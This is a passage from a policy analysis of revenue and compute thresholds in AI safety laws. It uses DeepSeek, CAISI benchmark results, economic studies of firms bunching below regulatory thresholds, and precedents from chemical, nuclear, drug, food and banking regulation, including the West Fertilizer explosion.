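This may soon become a practical question. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in a data center in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek set to raise at least $15 billion in Tencent-backed funding* (2026). If each chip ran at the average speed of the chips that trained V3, the full cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 22 days. Huxiu reports that Huawei can supply only about 16,000 chips at first. Those would take more than seven months to perform the same number of operations.

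If DeepSeek crosses the threshold in 2027, California would look at revenue from 2026. If DeepSeek's own sales came to $270 million, High-Flyer would have to contribute the other $230 million to reach $500 million. High-Flyer would need a return of about 15% to earn that much, assuming its size and fees stayed the same.

### How capable and how safe are its models?

Safe Superintelligence has released nothing for outsiders to test, but anyone can download and examine DeepSeek's models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. It committed to the benchmarks in advance, and two were not public, which makes it harder for a developer to train on the answers.

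CAISI combined the results with a method that psychologists use for exams, treating each model as a student and each task as a question. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then put the abilities on a scale where every 200 additional points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro multiplies its odds by about 12.5, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

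| Benchmark | V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Expert science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Competition mathematics (SMT 2025) | 96% | 94% | 99% |

CAISI judged V4 Pro to be similar to GPT-5 overall and about eight months behind the best American models. V4 Pro nearly matched the leading models at answering questions but fell well behind in longer practical work, including hacking. CAISI estimated the hacking score from a sample of the 285 challenges.

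DeepSeek's own results put its model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which suggested a gap of only two months. The choice of benchmarks explains much of the difference from CAISI's estimate. CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American industry, so a reader might suspect its choices, but it fixed its set of benchmarks beforehand, which reduces that worry. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a faulty setup less likely.

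There is less evidence on safety. In an earlier evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were less secure than American ones and warned of risks to consumers, application developers and national security. The V4 Pro evaluation measured capability and cost but did not test safeguards. Safeguards also protect less once the weights are public, since anyone can retrain the model to remove them.

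A model eight months behind the frontier may still be dangerous. CAISI compares V4 Pro to GPT-5, which came out a few months after Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had added stricter safeguards to Opus 4 because it might help with weapons. General ability is a poor guide to whether a model can help with weapons, so V4 Pro may not pose this danger, but a careful developer would have tested for it before releasing the weights.

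### Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot

Like DeepSeek, the Chinese companies Zhipu (which trades abroad as Z.ai) and MiniMax have built large models on small sales. Both had yearly sales well below $500 million when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The Decoder's *Chinese AI startups beat Silicon Valley to the public markets* reports that Zhipu aimed to raise $560 million and MiniMax up to $539 million. Either sum would pay for about ten training runs of 10^26 operations at the $56 million per run estimated earlier.

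Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, has raised money at a valuation of about $50 billion and hopes to sell up to $5 billion in shares early in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* (2026). The same article reports that Zhipu's shares rose by 2,000% in less than six months and then fell by more than 85% from their June peak. This is an extreme example of how share-price swings can make valuation an unreliable measure of size.

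DeepSeek's V4 Pro was the largest open-weight model when it was released, with 1.6 trillion parameters. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* compares it with 1.1 trillion for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and 754 billion for Zhipu's GLM-5.1. These totals don't measure training compute, which depends on the active parameters and the training data.

DeepSeek is unusual in having a rich affiliate. Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and Xiaomi have invested in Zhipu, but an investment alone does not make them affiliates, as with Nvidia's stake in Safe Superintelligence. If Zhipu trained a model using more than 10^26 operations before its revenue reached $500 million, it would probably be a much clearer case than DeepSeek of the revenue test exempting a capable developer.

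### Revenue or compute: which test is weaker?

DeepSeek supports one premise of the case against size exemptions, that a company with very little revenue can build a model fairly close to the best ones. It does not support the further claim that an exemption has let such a company escape the American duties. DeepSeek was also never poor. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying, "Money has never been the problem for us", and blaming limits on chip exports instead.

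DeepSeek is a better argument against the compute test than against exempting small developers. V3 equaled Llama 3.1 with a fraction of the chip hours, and V4.1 Flash seems to have matched V4 Pro in the same way within months. If developers keep finding such savings, a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of capable models. Lowering the American threshold to 10^25 would probably barely cover V4 Pro, and it would miss V4.1 Flash if the estimate above is right. It would also cover many more models that nobody considers dangerous.

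Defenders of the compute test can reply that it worked as intended. The legislators wanted to follow the most advanced systems, and CAISI estimated that DeepSeek was eight months behind those. This is a good reply if the law is meant to watch new dangers as they first appear, because regulators can then reasonably concentrate on the leading developers. But if the law is meant to prevent a given harm, being eight months behind only delays the danger, and anyone can download DeepSeek's models.

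### Can American states enforce duties on a foreign developer?

The size and compute tests in the state laws do not depend on where a developer is based, so if DeepSeek met those tests, it would have the same duties as a Californian company. Enforcing those duties against DeepSeek would be harder, because courts generally will not collect another government's fines. A state would need to find assets or business that DeepSeek does not want to lose.

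The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs* reports that DeepSeek has gained customers in the United States, which gives the states some leverage. But DeepSeek plans to list its shares in mainland China and does not depend on American investors. Facing fines of up to $1 million per violation in California, it might ignore the law or stop selling there.

A government could also forbid American cloud providers and app stores to offer DeepSeek's services. That would reduce casual use of its models but would not recover the weights, which DeepSeek released under a license that lets people copy and modify them freely. CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud-based Nvidia chips rather than DeepSeek's servers, and a criminal with enough money could do the same.

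A developer like DeepSeek might comply with some rules voluntarily. DeepSeek has published an English model card for V4 that covers the model's design, size and type of output, so it already provides part of the basic transparency report that California requires of smaller frontier developers. A company that wants foreign customers might also write a safety framework, though regulators would struggle to check whether the company followed it.

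Duties would probably not handicap American developers much against Chinese rivals, though some people argue that with such weak enforcement this would be their only effect. Full duties at $3 million a year would equal about 1% of DeepSeek's costs, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised more than $100 billion. American companies can also compete with DeepSeek on price. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less to run than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, but it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

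If foreign competition justifies lighter duties for American developers, it justifies them for developers of every size, including OpenAI. It therefore isn't a reason to exempt only companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

The argument is strongest for a small American lab that gives away its models, as DeepSeek does, competes with DeepSeek for the same users, and has very little revenue from its models to cover the cost of compliance. But if the lab can afford a training run of 10^26 operations, an extra $3 million a year is unlikely to decide whether it can compete.

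## Do firms stay small to avoid a threshold?

If the full duties begin above $500 million in revenue, a lab that expects to earn $501 million could save money by earning slightly less. Economists call an excess of firms just below a legal threshold "bunching", and they have measured it in several industries. Bunching is a hidden drawback of an exemption, because firms either produce less than they could or put effort into looking smaller. Economists can also use it to estimate what a rule costs, since a firm will not give up more to avoid a rule than the rule would cost it.

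### How economists measure bunching

Researchers first count the firms of each size. Most industries have many small firms and few large ones, so the count usually falls smoothly as size increases. Suppose a rule begins at 50 workers, and this pattern predicts 96 firms with 49 workers and 94 with 50. If researchers find 136 firms with 49 workers and only 64 with 50, there are 40 too many just below the threshold and 30 too few at it. The remaining shortfall of ten should appear at 51 or 52 workers.

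The smooth curve is hard to estimate because nobody can observe the same industry at the same time without the rule. Researchers can fit a curve to firms far from the threshold and extend it through the sizes near it, or use firm sizes from years when the rule did not exist. They can also check their method by looking at sizes where no rule begins, since bunching there would mean the method is flawed.

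How a threshold affects firm size depends on how its cost starts. If crossing it brings a fixed bill of $5 million, a firm just above the threshold earns less than one just below. Some firms that would have been slightly larger therefore stop at the threshold, which leaves more firms just below it and fewer just above. Much larger firms pay the bill and otherwise operate as before.

A cost can instead grow gradually, as with a charge of 1% on revenue above $500 million. Going over by one dollar then costs one cent, so firms have little reason to avoid sizes just above the threshold. But every firm above the threshold has slightly less reason to expand, so the whole upper part of the curve shifts down. Some rules, such as a payroll charge that covers every worker once a firm has 50, combine the two patterns.

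### France's 50-employee rules

When French companies reach 50 employees, they must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee, adopt a profit-sharing plan and send the government detailed monthly reports on labor contracts. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2012, revised 2016) studied the effects of these duties using tax records from 1995 to 2007.

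Garicano and colleagues found a sharp drop in the number of manufacturers at 50 workers. Firms just below that threshold were also reluctant to grow. Of those with 49 workers, 12% had the same number the next year, compared with 4% of those with 47. The number of firms at each size stayed lower well beyond the threshold, which indicates a cost that grows with the firm. They estimated that this cost was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labor. The estimate depends on how quickly a firm's efficiency is assumed to decline as it expands, and other assumptions gave figures from 0.7% to 5.9%.

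The jump in cost at the threshold was surprisingly small. A 2.3% tax on the wages of 50 workers equals 1.15 workers' yearly wages, but the study also estimated a fixed saving of 0.94 of a worker's yearly wage, perhaps because collecting the required information helps firms organize their work. The remaining cost was about a fifth of one worker's yearly wage, yet firms still avoided having between 50 and about 58 workers.

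The rules reduced national income by an estimated 3.4%, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Almost all of the 1.3% loss was the cost of compliance, and only 0.02% of national income was lost because too many people worked at small firms and too few at large ones. Bunching can therefore be obvious on a graph but do little damage to the economy.

Some French companies may have avoided the rules by splitting up. Garicano and colleagues found a drop at 50 workers among independent companies too, so splitting cannot explain the whole effect. But the drop was smaller when they added subsidiaries together, which suggests that some groups did divide their staff. Microeconomic Insights' *Why small isn't always beautiful* describes other ways around the threshold, including longer hours and more skilled workers, and notes that very productive firms cross it anyway because they would lose too much by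 staying small.

A threshold can also discourage firms from developing new products. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, examined patents at 182,347 French firms from 1994 to 2007. Larger firms were more likely to have a patent, but the share with one dipped just below 50 employees. Firms there might have differed in other ways, so the study also examined how firms responded when demand grew in their export markets. Firms generally patented more, but the increase was much smaller among those just below the threshold.

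Their model shows why a small tax can have a large effect at the threshold. Suppose a firm earns profit π from each product, and a tax at rate τ applies to all its profits once it has N products. The gain from adding the Nth product is

Nπ(1 − τ) − (N − 1)π = π(1 − Nτ).

Aghion and colleagues estimated that the French rules were equivalent to a 2.6% tax on profits. Their example figures imply a threshold of roughly 14 products. With a threshold of 14, a firm keeps only about 64% of the profit from the product that takes it over the threshold, while a firm already above it keeps 97.4% of the profit from each new product.

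They calculated that the rules reduced innovation across the economy by 5.7%, lowering annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Most of the lost innovation came from larger firms, which innovated less because of the continuing tax. Only patents for incremental improvements declined. These losses are a poor guide to the effects of AI thresholds because the full duties for AI developers are mostly a fixed cost, which would take very little of the profit from a large lab's next product.

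Bunching is often hard to find outside France. Garicano and colleagues cite studies of Italy, Portugal, Sri Lanka and India that found slower growth just below thresholds but relatively little effect on the distribution of firm sizes. Overlapping rules, uneven enforcement and poor data may have hidden any bunching. Aghion and colleagues think bunching is more visible in France because its many inspectors and strong unions make the rules hard to ignore.

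### Small listed companies in the United States

American securities law has lighter rules for companies with a small public float, the market value of shares that insiders and other affiliates do not hold. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires companies to assess their internal financial controls and have an outside auditor check them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) repeatedly postponed these requirements for companies with a float below $75 million.

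Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) found in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* that some companies stayed below $75 million because of the exemption. They found that these companies invested less, paid more cash to shareholders, reduced the number of shares held by outsiders and released more bad news, which can lower the share price.

In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022) studied that threshold and two others. They also found higher payouts and more bad news, but no clear change in investment or insider ownership. Companies near the thresholds mainly replaced shares with debt. The disagreement over investment matters because a company that cancels a factory loses output, while one that borrows to buy back shares may run its business as before.

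Share prices move too much for a company to land precisely on a threshold, so the bulge is spread out. Ewens and colleagues therefore plotted the share of companies below each size, with and without the rule, and measured the area A between the two curves. Suppose f is the usual density of companies near the threshold, and every company within a distance D above it shrinks to avoid the rule. The area is then roughly a triangle with base D and height fD, so

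A = fD²/2, and D = √(2A/f).

A company for which shrinking and complying cost the same would have had a float of about $95 million, which is $20 million above the $75 million threshold. Reducing its float by that much meant taking on more debt than was best for the company, at an estimated cost of $122,000 a year. Complying with the rules therefore also cost it an estimated $122,000 a year, after subtracting any benefit from following them.

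| Float threshold and years | Main relief below it | Largest company that would shrink | Yearly cost of the rules to that company |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million, 1994–2007 | Shorter disclosures | $27 million | $26,000 |
| $75 million, 2003–2007 | No Section 404 duties yet; later filing deadlines | $95 million | $122,000 |
| $700 million, 2012–2018 | Lighter disclosure and audit rules for newly listed companies | $838 million | $713,000 |

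These figures come from the 2022 draft. The published version, *Regulatory costs of being public* (2024), estimates that each set of rules costs companies near the thresholds a total of 1.2% to 1.8% of their market value. It estimates that all three sets together cost the median listed company 4.3%, with a range of 2.1% to 6.3% under different assumptions.

The wider effects were small. Columbia Business School reports that regulatory costs explain only about 7.3% of the fall in the number of companies going public. Most companies that stayed below a threshold did so for only a few years. Before 2012, the main benefit of staying below $700 million was 15 extra days to file reports, and Ewens and colleagues found no bunching at that threshold during those years.

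After 2012, companies bunched at $700 million, although the new rules cost the marginal company less than 0.1% of its float each year. Avoiding even this small cost was worthwhile because companies could borrow cheaply to reduce their float. Predicting whether AI companies will stay below a revenue threshold therefore requires knowing how easily they can change their revenue, as well as what the full duties cost.

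### A lab with $490 million in revenue

Nobody can estimate bunching at the AI thresholds yet. At most a handful of frontier developers are near $500 million in revenue, and the laws are new. If two labs were each equally likely to fall on either side of the threshold, both would be below it a quarter of the time by chance. Similarly, DeepSeek's V4 Pro may have been trained with close to 10^25 operations, the European compute threshold, but one model near a threshold is not evidence that its developer was aiming for it.

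An example can at least show the incentive. Suppose a lab has $490 million in revenue, and the full duties would cost it $5 million a year more than the basic ones. Each extra dollar of sales brings 20 cents of profit. The lab can grow to exactly $500 million without taking on the full duties, which adds $2 million in profit. Going further pays only if profit on the sales above $500 million exceeds $5 million, so revenue must pass

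$500 million + $5 million / 0.2 = $525 million.

Growth from $490 million must therefore bring more than $7 million in extra profit before crossing is the better choice. The break-even point is closer to the threshold if sales are more profitable:

| Profit on each extra dollar of sales | Revenue at which crossing pays | Growth needed from $490 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | $550 million | 12% |
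| 20 cents | $525 million | 7% |
| 50 cents | $510 million | 4% |

A lab that could grow by 5% a year would reach $514.5 million in the first year. If it earned 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of revenue, it would do better to stop at $500 million, giving up $2.9 million in profit to save $5 million. In the second year it could reach $540 million and would earn more by crossing the threshold, so the threshold would delay its growth by a year.

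A lab with $490 million in annual revenue that triples its revenue each year would reach $1.47 billion a year later. Staying at $500 million would mean turning away $970 million in sales, and losing the $194 million in profit from them, to save $5 million. If its sales grew steadily, its annualized revenue would go from $490 million to $525 million in about 23 days.

Many young labs lose money, so current profit understates what growth is worth to them. If investors value a lab at ten times its revenue, another $25 million in sales adds $250 million to its value. At a 10% discount rate, paying $5 million a year forever is equivalent to paying about $50 million once, so the lab would still choose to grow. Companies with slow growth and thin margins are the most likely to hold back, and few of them are likely to have one of the most advanced models.

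### What could a lab shift cheaply?

Ewens and colleagues consider gross revenue "much harder to manipulate" than public float, which supports the AI laws' use of revenue. But a lab within a few percent of the threshold could still move below it without turning customers away.

Timing is the easiest thing to change. A lab on course for $505 million could deliver a $15 million software license in January instead of December and finish the year at $490 million. Delaying only the bill would usually not be enough, because accountants generally record revenue when a company delivers the product or service. The January sale counts towards the next year's total, so a growing lab gains only one year.

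A lab could also change who sells its models. Suppose customers pay $520 million for the models, $150 million of it through a cloud company that keeps 20%. If the lab is legally the seller, it may record the full $520 million as revenue. If the cloud company is the seller for its portion, the lab may record only 80% of the $150 million, for a total of $490 million. The models and their users would be the same either way.

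Moving contracts to a foreign subsidiary would not keep the lab below the threshold, because the laws count affiliates' revenue. The lab would have to give up control of the business that makes the sales, for example by licensing its model to an independent company. That could cost the lab far more than $5 million a year if the independent company later raised its prices or switched to a rival's model.

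The compute test may be easier to avoid than the revenue test. A lab planning a training run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations could cut it by 5% and stay outside all three state laws, probably with little effect on the model's abilities. A lab planning a run of 5 × 10^26 operations would have to cut it by four-fifths to stay outside them.

### Making avoidance less worthwhile

The present laws guard against avoidance mainly by counting affiliates' sales towards a developer's size. The SEC defines an affiliate in a similar way, but its definition has the opposite effect. Affiliates' shares do not count towards the public float, so a listed company can look smaller by having more affiliated shareholders. Independent resellers are not affiliates, but an AI law could include their sales by counting everything customers pay for access to the developer's models, whoever the seller is.

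Averaging revenue over several years makes timing tricks less effective. Under a three-year average, moving a $15 million sale from December to January lowers the average by only $5 million. However, averaging also delays the duties for fast-growing labs. A lab with revenue of $100 million, $300 million and then $900 million averages $433 million, so it would remain exempt even though its latest annual revenue was far above the threshold.

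The SEC used a different multi-year test, under which a small company kept its lighter rules until its revenue or float had exceeded $25 million for two consecutive years. This test protects a company with one unusually good year, but it would give the lab that triples its revenue another year of lighter duties after reaching $1.47 billion.

A better rule for AI would apply the full duties after one year above the threshold and remove them only after two or three consecutive years below it. A lab could still delay a sale to postpone its first crossing, but once it had crossed, it would have to keep its revenue below the threshold for years to shed the full duties. Under the SEC's stricter rule for newly listed companies, a company that loses its relief cannot get it back.

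Legislators can also replace one large jump with several small ones. Suppose the $5 million in duties arrived in five steps of $1 million each, spaced well apart. At 20 cents of profit per dollar, each step would give labs a reason to avoid only the next $5 million of revenue, instead of $25 million. By the triangle formula, the total sales that labs hold back depend on the square of that distance. If labs were spread evenly across the range, five small steps would cause only a fifth as much lost revenue as one large step:

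5 × 5² / 25² = 125 / 625 = 1/5.

Each step would have to add a duty that the law can impose separately. For example, a law could require a lab to write a safety framework at $100 million in revenue, publish summaries of its risk assessments at $250 million and hire an outside auditor at $500 million. Lawmakers could also phase in the duties over time, such as by requiring the framework in the first year after a lab crosses the threshold and the audit in the second. This would save the lab money in the first year, but a slow-growing company that expects to be near the threshold for a decade would still have almost as much reason to stay below it.

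## How do chemical, nuclear, drug and banking laws treat small firms?

Chemical, nuclear and drug laws generally hold small firms to the same safety standard as large ones but charge them less or give them help. Food and banking laws go further and excuse small firms from some of the safety rules. A threshold can also be based on the danger rather than the size of the firm. A chemical plant that wants to stay below a limit on stored chlorine has to keep less chlorine, which makes its neighbors safer, whereas an AI lab that delays a sale to stay below a revenue limit does nothing to make its model safer.

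### Chemical plants

Two American agencies run separate programs to prevent chemical disasters. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) protects workers, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) protects the public outside the site. OSHA's rule, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020), applies to any process involving a listed chemical at or above a set quantity. The employer must analyze what could go wrong, train its workers, maintain its equipment and plan for emergencies. The EPA (1994) also used chemicals and their quantities to identify the sites it would cover when it drew up its own list.

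The quantity that triggers the rules depends on how dangerous the chemical is. OSHA's *List of Highly Hazardous Chemicals, Toxics and Reactives* sets the threshold at 100 pounds for phosgene, a gas used as a weapon in the First World War, 1,500 pounds for chlorine, and 10,000 pounds for anhydrous ammonia, a common fertilizer. The EPA's threshold for chlorine is 2,500 pounds, according to a US Department of Energy handbook (DOE 2004).

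Europe's main law on industrial accidents is known as Seveso III, after the Italian town where a chemical plant released a cloud of dioxin in 1976. The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), to give it its formal name, counts everything on a site and has two tiers:

| Rule | Chlorine needed for coverage | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA process safety | 1,500 pounds (0.7 tonnes) | Hazard analysis, training, maintenance, emergency planning |
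| EPA risk management | 2,500 pounds (1.1 tonnes) | Hazard assessment, prevention and emergency programs, a plan filed with the EPA |
| Seveso III, lower tier | 10 tonnes | Notice to the authorities, a written accident prevention policy |
| Seveso III, upper tier | 25 tonnes | The same, plus a detailed safety report and emergency plans |

Chlorine often comes in containers that hold 2,000 pounds. One container is enough to bring a process under OSHA's rule and two bring it under the EPA's, but a European site could keep eleven and remain just below the lower tier. None of these thresholds depends on the owner's revenue.

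An operator can't escape Seveso by storing several chemicals in amounts that each fall below the threshold. For substances with the same kind of hazard, the operator divides each quantity q by its threshold Q and adds the results. The site is covered if

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + ... ≥ 1.

Chlorine and fluorine are toxic gases that each have a lower-tier threshold of 10 tonnes. A site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 5 tonnes of fluorine scores 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, which is above 1, so it enters the lower tier. The upper-tier thresholds are 25 tonnes for chlorine and 20 tonnes for fluorine, which give the site a score of 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49, too low for the upper tier.

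Both systems lighten the duties for less dangerous sites. The EPA has three program levels, and the lowest is for processes whose worst accident would not significantly affect the public and that have had no accident with serious off-site effects in five years. Seveso also makes a small allowance for the firm itself, by requiring a site's safety management system to be proportionate to the hazards and to the complexity of the organization. A ten-person company can therefore have a simpler system than a refinery, but it still needs a prevention policy. In the United States, OSHA offers small businesses free safety advice and must consider an employer's size when setting a fine.

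### Nuclear power and medicines

Nobody may operate a commercial power reactor in the United States without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In January 2022, the NRC denied an application from Oklo, a start-up with no revenue, to build a very small reactor in Idaho, because the company had not provided enough information about possible accidents and safety systems. Oklo was in much the same financial position as a pre-revenue AI lab, but it still had to make its safety case before it could start the reactor.

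The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reduced fees for small entities mostly help businesses licensed to hold radioactive materials, such as firms that use them to inspect welds. A qualifying business pays at most a few thousand dollars a year, while the full fee can be several times higher. It must still control its radioactive source as carefully as a large company. Small reactors can also get lighter emergency planning rules, but this relief depends on how much radiation an accident could release, so a large utility with the same reactor would get it too.

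Drug law is similar. A company must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. In fiscal year 2025, the fee for an application that relied on clinical data was about $4.3 million. The FDA can waive this fee for a company's first application if the company has fewer than 500 employees, counting affiliates, and no approved drug on the market. The company must still run the clinical trials, which usually cost far more than the fee.

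The drug industry has many start-ups, so heavy safety duties do not necessarily prevent new firms from forming. But many eventually sell themselves or their drugs to a larger firm, partly because late-stage trials are expensive. The AI laws require much less. A lab can write a safety framework in weeks or months, and no state official has to approve its model before release.

In these three fields, small firms get relief mainly in the form of reduced fees and help, while the safety standard stays the same. By contrast, the three state AI laws remove most of the safety duties for developers below $500 million in revenue. Illinois also removes its fees for them.

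Three fields are a small sample, and legislators did not follow a single theory when they wrote the rules. Still, the reason for regulating small firms is easy to see for reactors and chemical tanks, because a single reactor or tank can cause a disaster whoever owns it. The reason is less obvious for drugs, since a drug with few patients can hurt only a few people. But a small company's drug can reach millions if it succeeds or if a large company buys it, and by then it is too late to start testing.

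### The West Fertilizer explosion

On the evening of April 17, 2013, a fire broke out in the closed warehouse of the West Fertilizer Company in West, Texas, a city of about 2,800 people. Volunteer firefighters arrived, and about 20 minutes after the first call, about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate fertilizer exploded. The company had about 15 employees and sold fertilizer to local farmers, according to the Senate testimony of Rafael Moure-Eraso, who chaired the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB). The CSB is a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot make or enforce rules.

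The explosion killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public and injured more than 260 people (CSB, *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion*, 2016). *Testimony of Rafael Moure-Eraso, Ph.D* (2013) put the number of homes destroyed or severely damaged at nearly 200. The blast also wrecked an apartment complex, a nursing home and two schools, which were empty at that hour. If enough of the injuries were serious, an AI incident with the same casualties would count as a catastrophe under the state AI laws.

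Insured losses came to about $230 million, but the company had only $1 million of insurance, an extreme case of the judgment-proof problem. One insurer had dropped the company a few years earlier for failing to fix safety problems, and its next insurer does not seem to have inspected the site.

Several sets of rules might have prevented the explosion or reduced the damage:

| Rule | Did it apply to the ammonium nitrate? |
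|---|---|
| OSHA process safety | No; the chemical was not on the list |
| EPA risk management | No; the chemical was not on the list |
| OSHA explosives standard of 1971 | Yes, but it allowed treated wooden bins and required sprinklers only above 2,500 tons |
| Homeland Security rules on chemical sites | Yes, but the company never filed the required form |
| Local emergency planning law | Yes; the company reported the chemical in 2012, but nobody seems to have planned for an explosion |
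| Fire code | No; Texas had no statewide code, and the county had not adopted one |

The company also stored 34,000 pounds of ammonia, which was on both federal lists. That was more than three times OSHA's threshold, but OSHA exempted retail sites, including any business that made more than half its income from selling to end users. West qualified because it sold mostly to farmers. The exemption also kept its ammonia in the EPA's middle program level. If OSHA's rule had covered the ammonia, the EPA would have put it in the strictest level. The hazard review that West filed with the EPA in 2011 listed toxic leaks, equipment failure and earthquakes, but not fire or explosion.

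Even the explosives standard did little in practice. OSHA had last inspected the site in 1985. Nationwide, the CSB found only 19 inspections between 1974 and 1999 that led to citations under the standard's ammonium nitrate section, and none from then until the explosion. The section is part of a rule whose title mentions only explosives and blasting agents, and the fertilizer industry's main trade group had told the EPA in 1997 that the section did not cover ordinary fertilizer dealers. After the explosion, OSHA found nine serious violations of the section at West.

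### Did the company's size matter?

The gap in the chemical lists mattered more than the company's size. Neither of the main federal programs would have covered a national chain with a billion dollars in sales that stored the same fertilizer in the same wooden bins. The retail exemption helped many small dealers, but it depended on who their customers were, not on their revenue.

OSHA had several chances to cover ammonium nitrate. It meant its original list to include chemicals with either of the two highest reactivity ratings, but it left off ammonium nitrate, which had one of them. The agency considered adding it in the late 1990s but dropped the idea. In 2002 the CSB recommended that OSHA and the EPA cover reactive chemicals more broadly, but neither had done so by the time of the explosion. The EPA's first list included high explosives in quantities of 5,000 pounds or more, but the agency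 removed them in 1998 to settle a lawsuit with explosives makers.

A law can also list the right chemical but set the threshold too high to cover a dangerous site. The European Union's Seveso III directive lists ammonium nitrate, but its lower-tier threshold for ordinary fertilizer grade is 1,250 tonnes. The West site had at most about 54 tonnes in its warehouse and another 91 in a railcar. It would have fallen outside Seveso as well, unless the fertilizer had failed European quality standards, which would have lowered the threshold to 10 tonnes.

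Size probably mattered indirectly. A large company would have been more likely to employ someone who knew about the explosives standard, and to attract inspectors. Since the 1970s, Congress has barred OSHA from routinely inspecting employers for safety if they have ten or fewer workers and are in industries with low injury rates. West had slightly too many workers to qualify, by Moure-Eraso's count, but rules like this one help explain why inspectors seldom visit small sites.

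The CSB found that West's owners usually fixed problems once an official pointed them out. When inspectors found in 2004 that the company had not refiled its plan for ammonia, it hired an insurer to write one. After a citation in 2006, it set up maintenance and inspection programs. This record suggests that West might have stored its fertilizer more safely if somebody had visited to explain the danger and check the bins. That is a reason to help small firms comply, but an exemption would have made such a visit even less likely.

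The CSB concluded that weak oversight, poor awareness of the hazard, inadequate emergency planning and the nearness of homes all made the accident worse (quoted in Texas Tribune, 2016). It asked OSHA and the EPA to consider adding fertilizer-grade ammonium nitrate to their lists. Seven years later, the request to the EPA was still open, and the EPA had promised only to evaluate the idea in a future action (CSB, *Status Change Summary*, 2023).

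In 2015, OSHA had also tried to narrow the retail exemption so that bulk fertilizer dealers would no longer qualify. A trade group for farm suppliers objected that this would cost the industry more than $100 million without improving safety, according to the Texas Farm Bureau's *Federal report released on West Fertilizer explosion*. The industry counted more than 3,800 affected sites, so its figures imply a cost of roughly $26,000 per site, which is modest compared with the damage from one explosion. But the benefit was uncertain, because the change concerned ammonia and West's ammonia tanks had survived the blast. A federal appeals court set the change aside in 2016 because OSHA had not gone through the required rulemaking.

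West shows that a tiny firm can pose a very large hazard, but it is a poor example of a firm-size exemption causing a disaster. Its closest parallel in AI law is a model like DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which the compute test misses just as OSHA and EPA rules missed ammonium nitrate.

### Exemptions for small farms and food producers

Food safety law is the best precedent for supporters of firm-size exemptions. Under the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011, the FDA's safety rules for fruit and vegetables do not cover farms that sell less than $25,000 of produce a year on average. Farms with less than $500,000 in food sales are exempt from most of the rules if they sell mainly to consumers, or to nearby restaurants and shops. Food processors with less than $1 million in sales have lighter duties. These limits rise with inflation. Businesses of every size are still forbidden to sell contaminated food.

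Sales are a reasonable measure here because a farm can poison only people who eat what it grows. Suppose one lettuce in 1,000 carries dangerous bacteria and each lettuce costs $2. A farm that sells $25,000 of lettuce a year sends out about 12 bad ones, and a farm that sells $25 million sends out 12,500. Even if the small farm were ten times as careless, it would do about a hundredth of the harm. The simple economic model of exemptions assumes this link between sales and harm.

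The exemption also exists partly because small farms and their supporters campaigned for it. But Congress let the FDA withdraw a farm's exemption if investigators link an outbreak of illness directly to that farm, or if conditions there put the public at risk. A similar rule for AI could impose the full duties on a small developer after a serious incident. That would help with dangers that give some warning, but not if the first accident was a catastrophe.

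### Banks and the $250 billion line

American bank law ties its strictest supervision to a bank's total assets. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required the Federal Reserve to apply tougher rules on capital, cash reserves and stress tests to bank groups with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion, though the Federal Reserve could still apply some of the rules to groups with at least $100 billion.

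Assets measure danger better for a bank than for a chemical store. A bank's assets are mostly loans and securities, bought with money it owes to depositors and other lenders. Losing a tenth of its assets would directly cost a $10 billion bank $1 billion and a $250 billion bank $25 billion. Many more borrowers and other banks may also depend on the larger bank. The direct loss cannot be much larger than the bank's assets. By contrast, the fertilizer that exploded at West Fertilizer was worth a tiny fraction of the $230 million in damage it caused.

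Banking law covers small banks too. Every bank needs a charter, must hold capital against losses and gets regular visits from examiners, though the smallest can use simpler capital rules and go longer between visits. A frontier AI developer with less than $500 million in revenue has no regular inspections.

| Field | What decides coverage | Main allowance for a small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical accidents | Quantity of a listed substance | Free advice, lower fines, simpler management systems |
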